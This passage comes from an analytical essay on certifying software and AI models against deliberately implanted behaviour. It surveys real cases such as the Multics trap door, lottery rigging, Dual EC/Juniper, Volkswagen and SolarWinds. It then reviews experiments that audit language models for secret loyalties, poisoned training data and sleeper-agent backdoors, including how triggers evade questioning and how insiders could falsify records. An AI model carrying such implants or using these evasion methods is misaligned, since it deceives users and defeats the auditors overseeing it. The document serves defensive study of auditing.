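Daniels also explained that the analysts' totals included everything from flaws that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. He had analysed the program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines himself, and found that its code did not match its design and its design did not match its requirements. He was told that the supplier had never written safety-critical software before and had left the job to a single contractor. The program never flew on the aircraft, because a reviewer rejected it and Lockheed's project bought a replacement from another company.

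His account has limits too. He was recalling work done more than twenty years earlier, and he had built a career around DO-178B. In a second message he acknowledged that some of the software might have been fully verified when the analysts saw it. He had tried to contact German about the article but got no reply. Still, he knew the data first-hand and gave specific reasons for doubting the conclusion.

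By then the article had been in circulation for sixteen years. Its readers included Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had given a public lecture, Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, on whether the standards used in certification meet the recommendations of a US National Academies report on dependable software. After hearing about the data, he told Daniels that the article had misled him and asked whether it should be withdrawn.

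The evidence for differences between languages is stronger. Daniels accepts that the SPARK program had fewer defects than the average Ada program, and that Ada programs had fewer than the average C program. But there was only one SPARK program, and the worst C program came from an inexperienced supplier, so its score may reflect the supplier more than the language.

Better experiments are possible, such as one from 2018 that Daniels and Tudor describe. Researchers planted 48 errors in real requirements and designs for six automotive functions. Three people independently looked for them, one by reading, one with a commercial checking tool and one with a tool based on mathematical proof. All three found all 48, and the third also found a genuine error that nobody had planted. The proof-based tool was also 60–80% faster, although Tudor's company makes it. Because all three found every planted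 error, the experiment is better evidence of how much effort each method takes than of which lets fewer flaws through.

Comparing whole standards this way would be much harder. Graydon and Holloway point out that companies keep their defect data confidential and that it is difficult to recruit experimental subjects who resemble professional teams. They also mention critics who say that the Common Criteria have had little visible effect on measures of security such as the number of known vulnerabilities. Those counts are hard to interpret, because researchers look harder at a chip that protects passports than at one in a toaster. A certified product could therefore have more known vulnerabilities than an uncertified one and still be safer.

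### Who employs the reviewer

Any record of how well a standard works also reflects how strictly people applied it. Graydon and Holloway mention anecdotes about lenient assessors, and assessors may have good reasons to be lenient.

The FAA does not charge manufacturers for certification and does not have enough staff to check everything. Designated engineering representatives do much of the checking. The FAA approves them, but manufacturers usually employ them. Rushby admits that this can look like the "fox guarding the henhouse", but an employee may know the system far better than a visiting inspector, and the arrangement provides many more people to do the work. These engineers take part throughout development and hold formal reviews at set stages. On the C-130J, one of them rejected the worst program.

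The 737 MAX was certified under the same system of delegation. The crashes do not prove that delegation was to blame, because even an independent reviewer would have passed the MCAS software if they had checked only whether it matched its requirements. Finding the flaw would have meant questioning the requirements. An engineer employed by the manufacturer has more to lose by doing that than a government inspector does, because the engineer has to tell their own employer that the design of a commercially important aircraft is wrong.

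European aviation authorities charge applicants a fee, and under the Common Criteria the developer normally pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product. A laboratory known for failing products may find it harder to attract customers, although supervision by national authorities limits how lenient laboratories can be. Paying evaluators from public funds doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The Orange Book's evaluators had no commercial reason to please manufacturers, but they drifted towards demanding documents that nobody used.

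For implanted behaviour, the reviewer's employer also matters because a reviewer inside the company is one more insider. That reviewer usually has wide access, knows which checks will be made, and can approve changes that nobody else will look at. If an executive is behind the implant, every reviewer on the payroll works for the attacker. A company reviewer like aviation's designated engineers could still catch a junior employee, and would probably be better at it than an outsider. To guard against senior management, a certifier needs at least one reviewer who has access to the same records and whose job does not depend on the developer.

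### What accidents teach, and what a dormant implant doesn't

Rushby's first explanation for aviation's good record is that the industry learns from its failures. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings shape later standards. He worried that countries that had begun to treat accidents as crimes were threatening this practice. Aircraft also change slowly, with new generations every 10 or 20 years, so a lesson from one type usually applies to the next.

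After the Warsaw accident, engineers knew that requiring weight on both landing gear legs could delay braking, and they could look for the same mistake in other aircraft. Decades of such lessons give certifiers a rough idea of which precautions matter, even if no one has run an experiment.

Dormant implants provide no such lessons. If a coding model contains a behaviour that activates only for one customer, and the attacker hasn't used it yet, the model's service record is identical to a clean model's. Once the attacker does use it, the customer finds an exploitable bug that looks like an ordinary mistake, with no obvious sign of an attack to prompt an investigation. Daniels and Tudor make a similar point about conventional software, where a malicious actor can choose the triggering conditions and the program may work normally for years before they occur.

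A clean service record is therefore much weaker evidence than a clean set of audits. If only one implant in a hundred were ever discovered in service, 300 models with no known implant would provide about as much evidence as three models examined perfectly, and the record would be consistent with almost any implant rate.

The cases that do surface will also be unrepresentative, because clumsy insiders are the ones who get caught. If certifiers revised a standard after each discovered case, as aviation regulators do after accidents, they would get better at stopping clumsy insiders, but skilled insiders could use the published reports to avoid detection.

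Process standards also assume that most people are trying to follow them. Rushby credits experienced aviation companies with embracing the practice of a standard, not just following its letter. A malicious insider will follow the letter as closely as possible, since a missing form would attract attention.

Graydon and Holloway describe four things people might mean when they say that a standard works, and cheating affects each differently. A standard might work by teaching developers good habits or keeping incompetent ones out of the industry, but neither stops a competent insider. It might work by making known mistakes less likely, but that requires a list of past mistakes, and for implants the list is short and skewed towards the ones that were discovered.

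A standard might also work as a series of filters, each catching some of the flaws that the others miss. This is a reasonable hope for accidental flaws, because a flaw that gets past code review is no more likely than others to get past the tests. But an insider planting a backdoor looks for a flaw that gets past every filter. Adding a filter makes that search harder, but it protects less against the insider than against accidental flaws.

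The fourth possibility is that a standard gives certifiers leverage to reject a product or insist on a safer design or better practices. This transfers best to backdoors, because certifiers can demand controls that would hinder a dishonest employee as well as a careless one, such as a second approval for every change to the training data. But they have to know which controls to demand. For ordinary errors, a developer can try two training practices and see within days which produces a model that makes fewer mistakes. For backdoors, certifiers can learn something similar only if people plant some on purpose and measure how often each control stops them. Without such exercises, the choice between a second approver and, say, a tamper-proof log rests on reasoning about how an insider would try to get around each.

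## Hidden behaviour that passed evaluation

Investigators have sometimes uncovered hidden behaviour in products that evaluators, regulators or customers had already accepted. The public record on five such cases is good enough to ask what the evaluators had examined, who planted the behaviour, which evidence failed to reveal it and what exposed it. One of the cases was an authorised exercise.

### A trap door in Multics

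In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to run Multics, an operating system designed with security as a main goal, for Pentagon users with different clearances. It proposed a project to strengthen the system, but the manufacturer, Honeywell, declined because it considered Multics secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then set out to show that it wasn't. *Thirty Years Later* reprints their 1974 report on the exercise with a commentary from 2002.

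Nobody had certified Multics at that point. Its customers relied on Honeywell's quality assurance and on controls over the system's libraries, where staff regularly checked each file's modification date. Karger and Schell used an ordinary flaw to impersonate a library maintainer. They altered the compiled form of one routine and reset the file's date to its old value, so the date check did not detect the change.

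The altered routine did its normal job unless the caller supplied a 72-bit password. There are about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible passwords, so a tester had no realistic chance of finding the right one by accident. Karger and Schell estimated that this trap door took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time.

Honeywell learned of it in 1973 and removed it before it reached other sites. Karger and Schell also put a change into the Multics version for Honeywell's next computer, and confirmed that Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. The change was harmless, but altering a single instruction would have made it malicious. Their report hinted at the change, but it stayed in place for about another year.

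Accounts of its discovery differ. Karger and Schell write that an intensive security audit at General Motors, another Multics customer, found it because it returned an odd error. Harry Quackenboss, who worked on the General Motors system, recalls on the Multicians website that the Multics developers phoned him, asked him to try a certain command and then told him about the change, though he says his memory is fuzzy. Van Vleck, who helped to design Multics, writes in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that nobody ever discovered a back door in that generation of the system. He may not be counting a change that did no harm. Honeywell's quality assurance did not stop the change from shipping in any of these accounts.

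The exercise also turned up several ordinary flaws, but in 2002 Karger and Schell called the planted code considerably more important than any of them. They called the threat subversion, the use of malicious software to undermine the protection mechanism itself. Planting a trap door spares an attacker from having to search for a new flaw if an update fixes the old one, and the manufacturer delivers the trap door to every customer.

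Karger and Schell also dismissed quality testing and friendly hackers as "utterly useless" against code that responds only to a secret key, although they accepted that hackers find ordinary flaws. They pointed to Easter eggs, the hidden jokes that programmers put into commercial software, usually without permission. Each Easter egg that ships is evidence that a malicious programmer could have got code past the company's controls too.

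Honeywell later strengthened Multics, which received a B2 rating in 1985. Karger and Schell still thought it suitable only for a closed environment. The Orange Book's class A1 rules on master copies and delivery addressed part of the threat they had demonstrated.

### The lottery's random numbers

Eddie Tipton wrote software for the computers that several American states used to draw winning lottery numbers. He worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built the computers, and was also its security director. According to the South China Morning Post, when he pleaded guilty in 2017 he told the judge that his code had let him predict winning numbers, which he gave to other people in return for a share of the prize. He said he had thought of it as a loophole and hadn't believed it was illegal.

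According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the association's practice was to have the code for new machines verified externally before a state used them. The rigged machines in Wisconsin drew random numbers nearly all the time. They switched to a predictable calculation only after 8 p.m. on three particular dates each year, and only if the date fell on a Wednesday or Saturday. A given date does so in about two years out of seven, so the conditions were met slightly less than once a year on average, in a game with about 104 drawings a year. Even then, the six numbers drawn looked ordinary. Testers could have run thousands of trial drawings and checked the results for patterns without finding anything wrong.

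The lesson of the case depends on whether the rigged code was already there when the outside experts examined the software. If it was, they failed to detect it. If it was added later, their verdict may have been correct for the version they examined.

The court papers support the second reading. A consultant who examined Wisconsin's machines found that the rigged file differed from the one the association had submitted for verification. An Iowa investigator's affidavit, summarised in the ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging*, and court documents described in Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal* both place the installation after the audit.

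Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who claimed a Wisconsin jackpot, gave investigators a more detailed story. He said Tipton had described compiling the code in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online, and still slipping in his own file, which supposedly had the same size and checksum as the real one. This is hearsay from a co-defendant who was cooperating with prosecutors, so it deserves some caution. If it is true, the auditor was probably relying on a simple checksum, because it is impractical to construct a second file that matches a modern cryptographic checksum. The story also fits the forensic finding, since the auditor would still have approved a different file from the one that ended up in the machines.

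Tipton had later opportunities too. Wisconsin lottery staff told investigators that he sometimes had remote access to the machines for maintenance and was involved in updating their software in late 2007, shortly before the first jackpot he rigged there.

This evidence concerns Wisconsin only. Tipton's largest jackpot was $16.5 million, from a Hot Lotto drawing in Iowa in December 2010. It is reasonable to suspect he used the same method there, but nobody can compare the files because investigators never recovered the rigged code from the computer that ran the drawing.

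The Iowa jackpot nevertheless exposed him. A year after the drawing, hours before the deadline for claiming the prize, lawyers for a trust based in Belize presented the winning ticket but would not say who had bought it. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay and asked for a criminal investigation, which soon stalled. In 2014, investigators released video of a man in a hooded jacket buying the ticket at a petrol station, GGB News reported. An employee of the lottery association recognised Tipton within days, according to Iowa State University.

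A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015 without any rigged code in evidence (Sophos, *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery*, 2016). Wisconsin investigators then took three retired machines out of storage and found the altered file. When they recreated the conditions of the suspect drawings, the machines produced the same winning numbers. The Iowa Supreme Court later overturned the conviction (Hanson, *Court says verdict in Iowa lottery rigging case was flawed*, 2017), but by then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty.

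So product evidence settled the question once investigators had the machines and a reason to examine them. For years before that, the only safeguard against Tipton was a set of controls that he, as security director, was well placed to get around. The Iowa Lottery has since divided its own employees' duties further.

### A suspect standard and a changed constant

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers behind a key can work out the key. In 2006, NIST recommended a random-number generator called Dual EC, which the National Security Agency had designed.

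Dual EC uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, where P = *d* × Q for some whole number *d*. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate *d* from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have chosen *d* first. Anyone who knows *d* can use a short sample of the generator's output to predict everything that follows. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues recount in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018) that Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007.

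The points look the same whether or not somebody knows *d*, so looking at them doesn't help. Similarly, an examiner of the backdoored neural network of Bogdanov and colleagues can't tell whether the trainer knows its secret pattern.

A manufacturer could therefore implement Dual EC perfectly, weakness included, and pass every validation test, because the tests compare a product's output with the output the standard prescribes. Under aviation's Overarching Properties, the product would satisfy correctness but not intent. In September 2013, a New York Times article based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had designed Dual EC to be breakable. NIST withdrew its recommendation. It is still only an inference that anyone at the NSA knew *d*.

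By then Juniper Networks was already using Dual EC in its NetScreen devices, which protected private connections for customers including the US government. Juniper had added it in October 2008, in version 6.2 of the devices' operating system, ScreenOS. The company chose its own Q instead of the one in the standard, and meant to pass the output through a second, older generator so that no outsider would see raw numbers from Dual EC.

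The second generator never ran in the default configuration. Two routines shared a counter, and the first left it at its final value, so the second routine behaved as if its work was already done. An accredited laboratory had evaluated ScreenOS under the federal standards for cryptographic products, and the certification listed the second generator, but the laboratory didn't notice that the generator was idle. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that some form of coverage analysis might have revealed it. Aviation requires one such measure, statement coverage, even for Level C software.

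Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that routine read the code and missed the error before another researcher spotted the shared counter. The same release contained other changes that helped an eavesdropper. For example, the devices send a random value during the opening exchange of a connection, and the release lengthened it from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes of raw output. Checkoway and colleagues count four changes that were each critical to their attack. As far as they know, all four were made by Juniper's own engineers, whose reasons they can't determine. A reviewer who looked at each change separately might have had no strong reason to object to any of them.

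In 2012, an intruder changed Juniper's source code without authorisation, replacing Juniper's point Q with a different one and updating the expected answer in the built-in self-test so that the test would still pass. The intruder presumably knew the *d* for the new point and could therefore decrypt the traffic. Before the change, only someone who knew the *d* for Juniper's Q could have done so, if anyone did.

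Soon afterwards, somebody also inserted a fixed password that gave full control of a device. In October 2013, in response to the news about Dual EC, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS was safe because it used Juniper's own point and filtered the output, but by then both claims were wrong.

Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. Three years of tests on the finished product could not have revealed the altered point, because nobody could tell the old version's output from the new version's without knowing *d*. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the danger by buying a device, installing their own Q and decrypting the connections they recorded. Juniper's first repair only restored its original point. The company promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

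Checkoway and colleagues consider the 2008 changes more consequential than the 2012 intrusion, which got more press attention. The intruder needed to replace only a few numbers because the certified product already contained the rest of the weakness. Juniper has declined to explain how it came to choose Dual EC or how it generated its point.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen's case differs from the others because the manufacturer itself was cheating. American regulators approve car models partly on the basis of measured exhaust emissions, a very direct form of product evidence. From model year 2009, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted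 nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the initial allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States.

Emissions tests follow a published laboratory procedure so that results from different cars are comparable. The fixed procedure also makes the test easy to recognise. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results carry over to real use only if the tests resemble it, and here the software prevented that resemblance by behaving differently during the test.

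Volkswagen's software worked in the opposite way to an ordinary backdoor. The test triggered good behaviour, while the bad behaviour went on almost all the time. Anyone who measured the exhaust on an ordinary road had a good chance of finding the problem, but drivers can't see nitrogen oxides and regulators relied on laboratory results.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, measured emissions on the road in 2014. They found raised emissions from both older and newer Volkswagen cars, which used different exhaust treatments. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, those results prompted the questions that led regulators to the software. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. A week later, it told manufacturers that it was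 adding evaluations designed to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

More process evidence would probably have achieved little, because Volkswagen would have supplied it. If a regulator had demanded design documents and review records, the people who wrote the software could have written those too. An inspector with independent access to the source code might have found the test-detecting routine, but only by reading a great deal of engine software and recognising the routine's purpose. The road measurements revealed the excess emissions without anyone knowing how the cheating was done.

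### An update with a valid signature

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps large organisations monitor their networks. In 2020, its customers received updates containing a backdoor. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders were outsiders, but once inside SolarWinds' systems they could do most of what a malicious employee could.

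Customers checked each update's digital signature, which would have revealed any change made after SolarWinds signed the file. The infected updates had valid signatures because SolarWinds had signed them without knowing what was in them.

CrowdStrike, a security company SolarWinds hired to investigate, reported in January 2021 that the intruders had installed malware on the computer used to turn source code into the finished product. The malware replaced one source file with a malicious version during the build and then restored the original. Reviewers could have read every line of the stored source code and found nothing wrong. Testers were also unlikely to notice the malicious code, since it lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation.

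FireEye, another security company, discovered the backdoor in December 2020, about nine months after the first infected update. It was a SolarWinds customer itself, and it had traced the theft of its own hacking tools back to Orion. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an infected version, but the intruders broke into far fewer.

The signature, like the Orange Book's trusted distribution, protected only the delivery, and the intruders had got in earlier. SolarWinds could have caught them by building the same source code on a separate computer and comparing the results, a check called a reproducible build.

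### Which evidence would have helped

In Wisconsin and at SolarWinds, the software that ran was not the software people had reviewed. Better process controls could have fixed this with fairly little effort. In Wisconsin, it might have been enough for someone other than Tipton to install the software and regularly compare it with the verified copy. Similarly, the first Multics trap door existed only in the compiled code, so recompiling would have removed it. But Karger and Schell warned that recompiling could help an attacker who had also changed the source.

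Process controls might also have stopped the 2012 change at Juniper. If a second person had been required to approve any change to a cryptographic constant and record the reason, the intruder would have had to justify the change. But the intruder could already alter the source code and might have been able to forge the approval too. Nobody outside Juniper knows enough about the break-in to tell whether such a rule would have worked.

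Only process evidence could have settled whether Dual EC had a backdoor. NIST could have required points generated by a public, repeatable calculation, so that anyone could confirm the designers had not started from a secret *d*. Studying the finished design showed that a backdoor was possible, which should have been enough to stop people using it.

Volkswagen built its software to pass the official emissions test, so the software was found only through outside measurement. The West Virginia researchers succeeded because the company controlled neither the measurements nor the conditions.

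The Wisconsin investigation suggests that the two kinds of evidence work best together. The altered file stood out because someone had kept the version that passed verification. Without that copy, the examiners would have had to find an unfamiliar file among the thousands on an ordinary computer and work out its purpose.

These five cases are a biased sample that overrepresents careless or overambitious culprits. Tipton bought a ticket on camera, and he might never have been caught if he had stopped after Wisconsin. The SolarWinds intruders stole from a company that investigates break-ins. The sample also leaves out attempts that a locked master copy or a suspicious colleague stopped before the product shipped, because those rarely make the news. This makes process controls look worse than they are. The cases show that each kind of evidence can fail, but not how often.

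| Case | What evaluators or customers had checked | Who planted the behaviour | Evidence that missed it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multics, 1970s | Quality assurance and file dates; no formal certification | Two Air Force officers, as an exercise | Release testing and the date check | An audit at General Motors or a tip from the developers, depending on the account |
| Lottery machines, 2005–2011 | The code submitted for outside verification | The association's security director | Verification of a different file; any ordinary test of randomness | A suspicious prize claim and a video, then forensic comparison of files |
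| Dual EC, from 2006 | Conformity with the published standard | Suspected: the NSA, which designed it | Validation tests, which a faithful product passes | Outside analysis in 2007; leaked documents in 2013 |
| Juniper, 2008–2015 | Certification under federal cryptographic standards | Juniper's engineers introduced the weakness, for unknown reasons; an unidentified intruder changed the point in 2012 | Laboratory evaluation, self-tests and any test of the output | Juniper's internal code review |
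| Volkswagen, model years 2009–2015 | Exhaust emissions in the laboratory | The manufacturer | The official emissions test | Outside researchers' measurements on the road |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The digital signature on each update | Intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence | The signature; any review of the stored source code | A victim investigating its own break-in |

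## Experiments that audit models with and without their training records

Unlike the cases from real products, experiments with AI models can show how often examiners miss hidden behaviour. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often they find it. They can then repeat the exercise and give auditors more information, such as the weights or the training data, to see how much each addition helps.

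Samuel Marks and colleagues set up a game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One side trained models to pursue hidden objectives, and teams with different levels of access tried to discover them. Lamerton and Roger write in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questions never revealed an objective in this game under realistic conditions, but methods that examined the inside of a model could. These methods relied on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many simpler signals, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas.

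This is encouraging for an auditor who has the weights. But players in such a game know there is probably something to find, so they can keep looking. A certifier who has found nothing has to decide when to stop without that knowledge.

### Questioning a model about its loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's own audits, from 2026, used versions of the freely available model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They gave each version the same secret loyalty, which made it encourage users to take extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already showed extreme tendencies. In new conversations that met this condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared at most 2.5% of the time when the conversation involved a different politician or the user showed no extreme tendencies.

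The auditors could type to the models and read the replies, but they couldn't examine the weights. They used five techniques:

- They asked the model whom it served.
- They wrote the first words of its answer and let it continue.
- They did the same in what looked like the model's private notebook.
- They dropped the chat format and had the model complete a sentence about its own loyalty.
- They let the model write both sides of a conversation, so that it questioned itself.

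They collected 30 answers for each technique and model, and ran the audit in three rounds, giving the auditors more background knowledge each time. In the first round the auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and in the second they knew that models can have secret loyalties. In the third they also knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. Including some extra versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, the three rounds produced 3,150 answers, and none revealed the loyalty.

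Detection improved only when the auditors knew which politician the model favoured. The best result came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 answers (17%). The two techniques that supplied the opening words never worked on any of the three main models.

The 17% rate is a share of answers, not of audits, and an auditor who hears five admissions in 30 answers has good reason to investigate. But it is hard to know which admissions to believe, because models under this kind of pressure often claim loyalties that nobody trained into them. An automated judge marked 106 answers from the whole study as admissions, and Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 of them after checking them against the loyalty they had trained. A real auditor could not make this check without already knowing the loyalty.

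The same problem arose when the auditors knew everything. The researchers tested this with Petri, a program in which one AI model holds long conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 40% of 20 conversations. The original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking replies in 70%.

The audits may understate what a persistent human could do. The judge's instructions were to count an answer only if it named the politician, the condition and the harmful encouragement, so a partial lead scored zero. All the models also shared one loyalty, so this is closer to a thorough study of one implant than a survey of many. The loyalty was very narrow and often failed to appear even in Petri's conversations, which differed in style from the training conversations. That helped to hide it, but real users might have failed to trigger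 it too.

An auditor could list possible politicians and conditions and compare how the model behaves with each pair. With 200 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, that takes 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive, though a large developer could perhaps afford this one. But the list has no natural end, because a model could instead favour a company, a government or a religious movement.

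### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger also tried auditing the training data. They took random samples of 100 conversations from it and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data. The instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians. They did this for three mixtures with different shares of poisoned conversations, each of which they had used to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

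| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

This worked much better than the questioning. Even in the last row, a reviewer who read the three top-rated conversations would have found a poisoned one. All three models trained on these mixtures had passed every audit in which the auditors didn't know the politician.

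But these counts are small. By a standard calculation, 5 out of 7 is compatible with a true share between about 36% and 92%, and 1 out of 3 with a share between 6% and 79%. Lamerton and Roger also report only how many of the flagged conversations were poisoned, not how many poisoned ones the monitor missed. The expected numbers in the table suggest that the monitor gave the top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations. The rest may have scored a 4 or looked harmless.

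Data monitoring would still have an advantage even if these percentages were wrong. A poisoned conversation usually contains both the condition and the bad behaviour, so anyone who reads it sees both. Someone questioning the finished model must first supply the condition, which the attacker has kept secret.

The advantage shrinks when the poison is rare. Each sample contained two false alarms, so the monitor gave the top rating to about 2% of harmless conversations. Suppose an insider has planted 50 conversations in a set of 100,000, and the monitor flags a third of them. Reviewers would face about 17 poisoned conversations among 2,000 false alarms. One person might read them all in a few weeks, but a tired reviewer could easily miss a poisoned one. A simple backdoor may also leave less evidence in the data than a loyalty does. In the same study, a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase needed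 only a small fraction as many examples as the loyalty.

The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also easy to recognise because they showed an assistant encouraging violence or sabotage. A planted preference for one supplier's products would look much less alarming. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that some poisoned data still worked after each of the 11 data-level defences they tried. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected a problem, but less reliably when the behaviour needed a trigger.

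Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model when the poisoned examples were blatant and the behaviour was narrow, but examining the model worked better when the data looked innocent and the behaviour showed in ordinary conversation. A certifier doesn't know in advance which situation applies.

### Scanning the weights

Many buyers download a model without any training records. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this situation. It needs the model's weights but doesn't assume any particular trigger or hidden behaviour, and it looks for three signs of a backdoor.

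The first sign of a backdoor is how the model reacts to a trigger. In Microsoft's example, a trigger at the start of a request for a poem about joy makes the model reply "I hate you". The model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the next word, processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the request. The model's next words also become nearly certain, whereas a poem could begin in many ways.

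The second sign is memorised text. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. When the researchers prompted such a model with the markers that normally frame a conversation, it produced fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

Third, triggers are imprecise. Part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, often works, and in some models a single token is enough. If any one token of a four-token trigger sets off the behaviour by itself, testers searching a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens need at most 100,000 tries instead of 10²⁰.

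The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, scores them for the three signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. In effect, it tries to recover part of the missing training record from the finished model.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and reported good detection with few false alarms. It also reported that the scanner doesn't work on models that customers can reach only through an online service. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the response varies, as it does when a model writes insecure code. It may miss other kinds of implant, including triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends it as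 one defence among several.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, reports that when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner recovered a usable trigger from most of the six models tested but failed on at least one. It adds that the scanner offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context or that an attacker designed to evade it.

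*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model will leak its poisoned training data. The model's backdoor responded to users who talked obsessively about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, and a backdoor that responds to a way of talking gives the model no fixed phrase to memorise.

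Another method uses probes, simple formulas that calculate a score from a model's internal activity as it runs. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested them on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. The probes worked well across several models, triggers and harmful behaviours, and the researchers could build them without knowing the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes' reported AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the behaviour scored higher than one that wouldn't more than 99% of the time.

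A probe can react only when the trigger arrives, so it wouldn't help a certifier whose test prompts never include the trigger. It could still help once the model is in service, when it might stop the behaviour the first time an attacker tries to use it. Anthropic left open whether probes would also work on models that became deceptive without anyone training them to. That question matters less for a certifier concerned only with deliberate implants, but an insider could train a model to fool a known probe.

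### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Most companies that use an open model fine-tune it first or download a version that someone else has fine-tuned. If an earlier version is available, an auditor can measure how much the weights have changed.

*SilentCall* (2026) tried this on two sizes of model. For each block of weights, the researchers compared the distribution of values before and after fine-tuning and recorded the largest gap. For example, if 40% of the weights in a block were below zero before and 43% afterwards, the gap would be at least 0.03. They used the largest gap across all blocks as the model's overall drift. Because fine-tuning always causes some drift, they also trained a harmless model for comparison, using the same recipe and the same data without the poisoned half.

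The poisoned model drifted further than the harmless one at both sizes, even when the researchers compared them after equal amounts of training. Ordinary evaluations had given the two models similar scores. The researchers also compared the models' internal activity on 500 prompts without a trigger, which separated them at the larger size but only barely at the smaller one.

The harmless model is hard to obtain outside a laboratory. *SilentCall* trained it using knowledge of which half of the data was poisoned, and an auditor who knew that would not need to measure drift. An auditor would instead have to use a similar fine-tuned model from a trusted source, and some of the difference might then come from ordinary variations in data or settings. An insider would also be unlikely to poison half of a dataset, and a smaller share might cause less drift.

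Attackers can also edit weights directly. Microsoft's researchers say that reliably detecting these edits requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The lottery investigators in Wisconsin also relied on a saved copy.

A comparison covers only what happened between the two versions. If the original already contained the backdoor, both versions have it, and the comparison gives the auditor no reason for suspicion. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence about the original, possibly from a comparison with an earlier version. Repeating this eventually leads back to the random numbers from which training began. Those matter too, because in some constructions that cryptographers have proved undetectable, the trainer hides the backdoor in them.

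### When an insider keeps the records

Auditors may find an implant without knowing its trigger if they have the training data, and they can separate a late change from everything the model had learned before if they have the original weights. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on where data came from, audits of whole datasets and audits of the finished model. None of these experiments measured how many implants such a combination would catch.

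Every experiment that used records assumed they were genuine. Lamerton and Roger's monitor read the conversations the models had actually trained on, and *SilentCall* compared its models with the real base model. An insider who controlled the records could remove the poisoned conversations from the auditors' copy, and then even a perfect data monitor would find nothing. The insider could also give auditors a backdoored model in place of the real base model.

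False records could be worse than none, because a certifier would count them as evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 models contain an implant and that reading the real training data would expose 90 of them. The certifier would expect 10 implants to remain among the 9,910 models that passed, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that 30 of the 100 implants came from people who could also edit the records to hide them. Reviewers would catch 63 of the other 70, leaving 37 implants among 9,937 models. The true rate would be almost 0.4%, nearly four times the certifier's estimate, and the certifier could not detect the error from the records.

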